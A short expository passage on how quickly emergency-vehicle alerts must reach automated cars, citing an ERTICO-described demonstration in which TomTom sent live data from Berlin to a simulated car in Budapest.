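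An alert that takes two minutes may arrive in time to keep taxis out of a street that firefighters are about to close, but not to clear the way for an ambulance 20 seconds behind. An ambulance that close requires a message sent straight to the car. ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, describes a demonstration in which the mapping company TomTom sent live data about an emergency vehicle in Berlin to a simulated automated car in Budapest. The data arrived correctly, but a simulation cannot show whether a real car would find somewhere to pull over in time.
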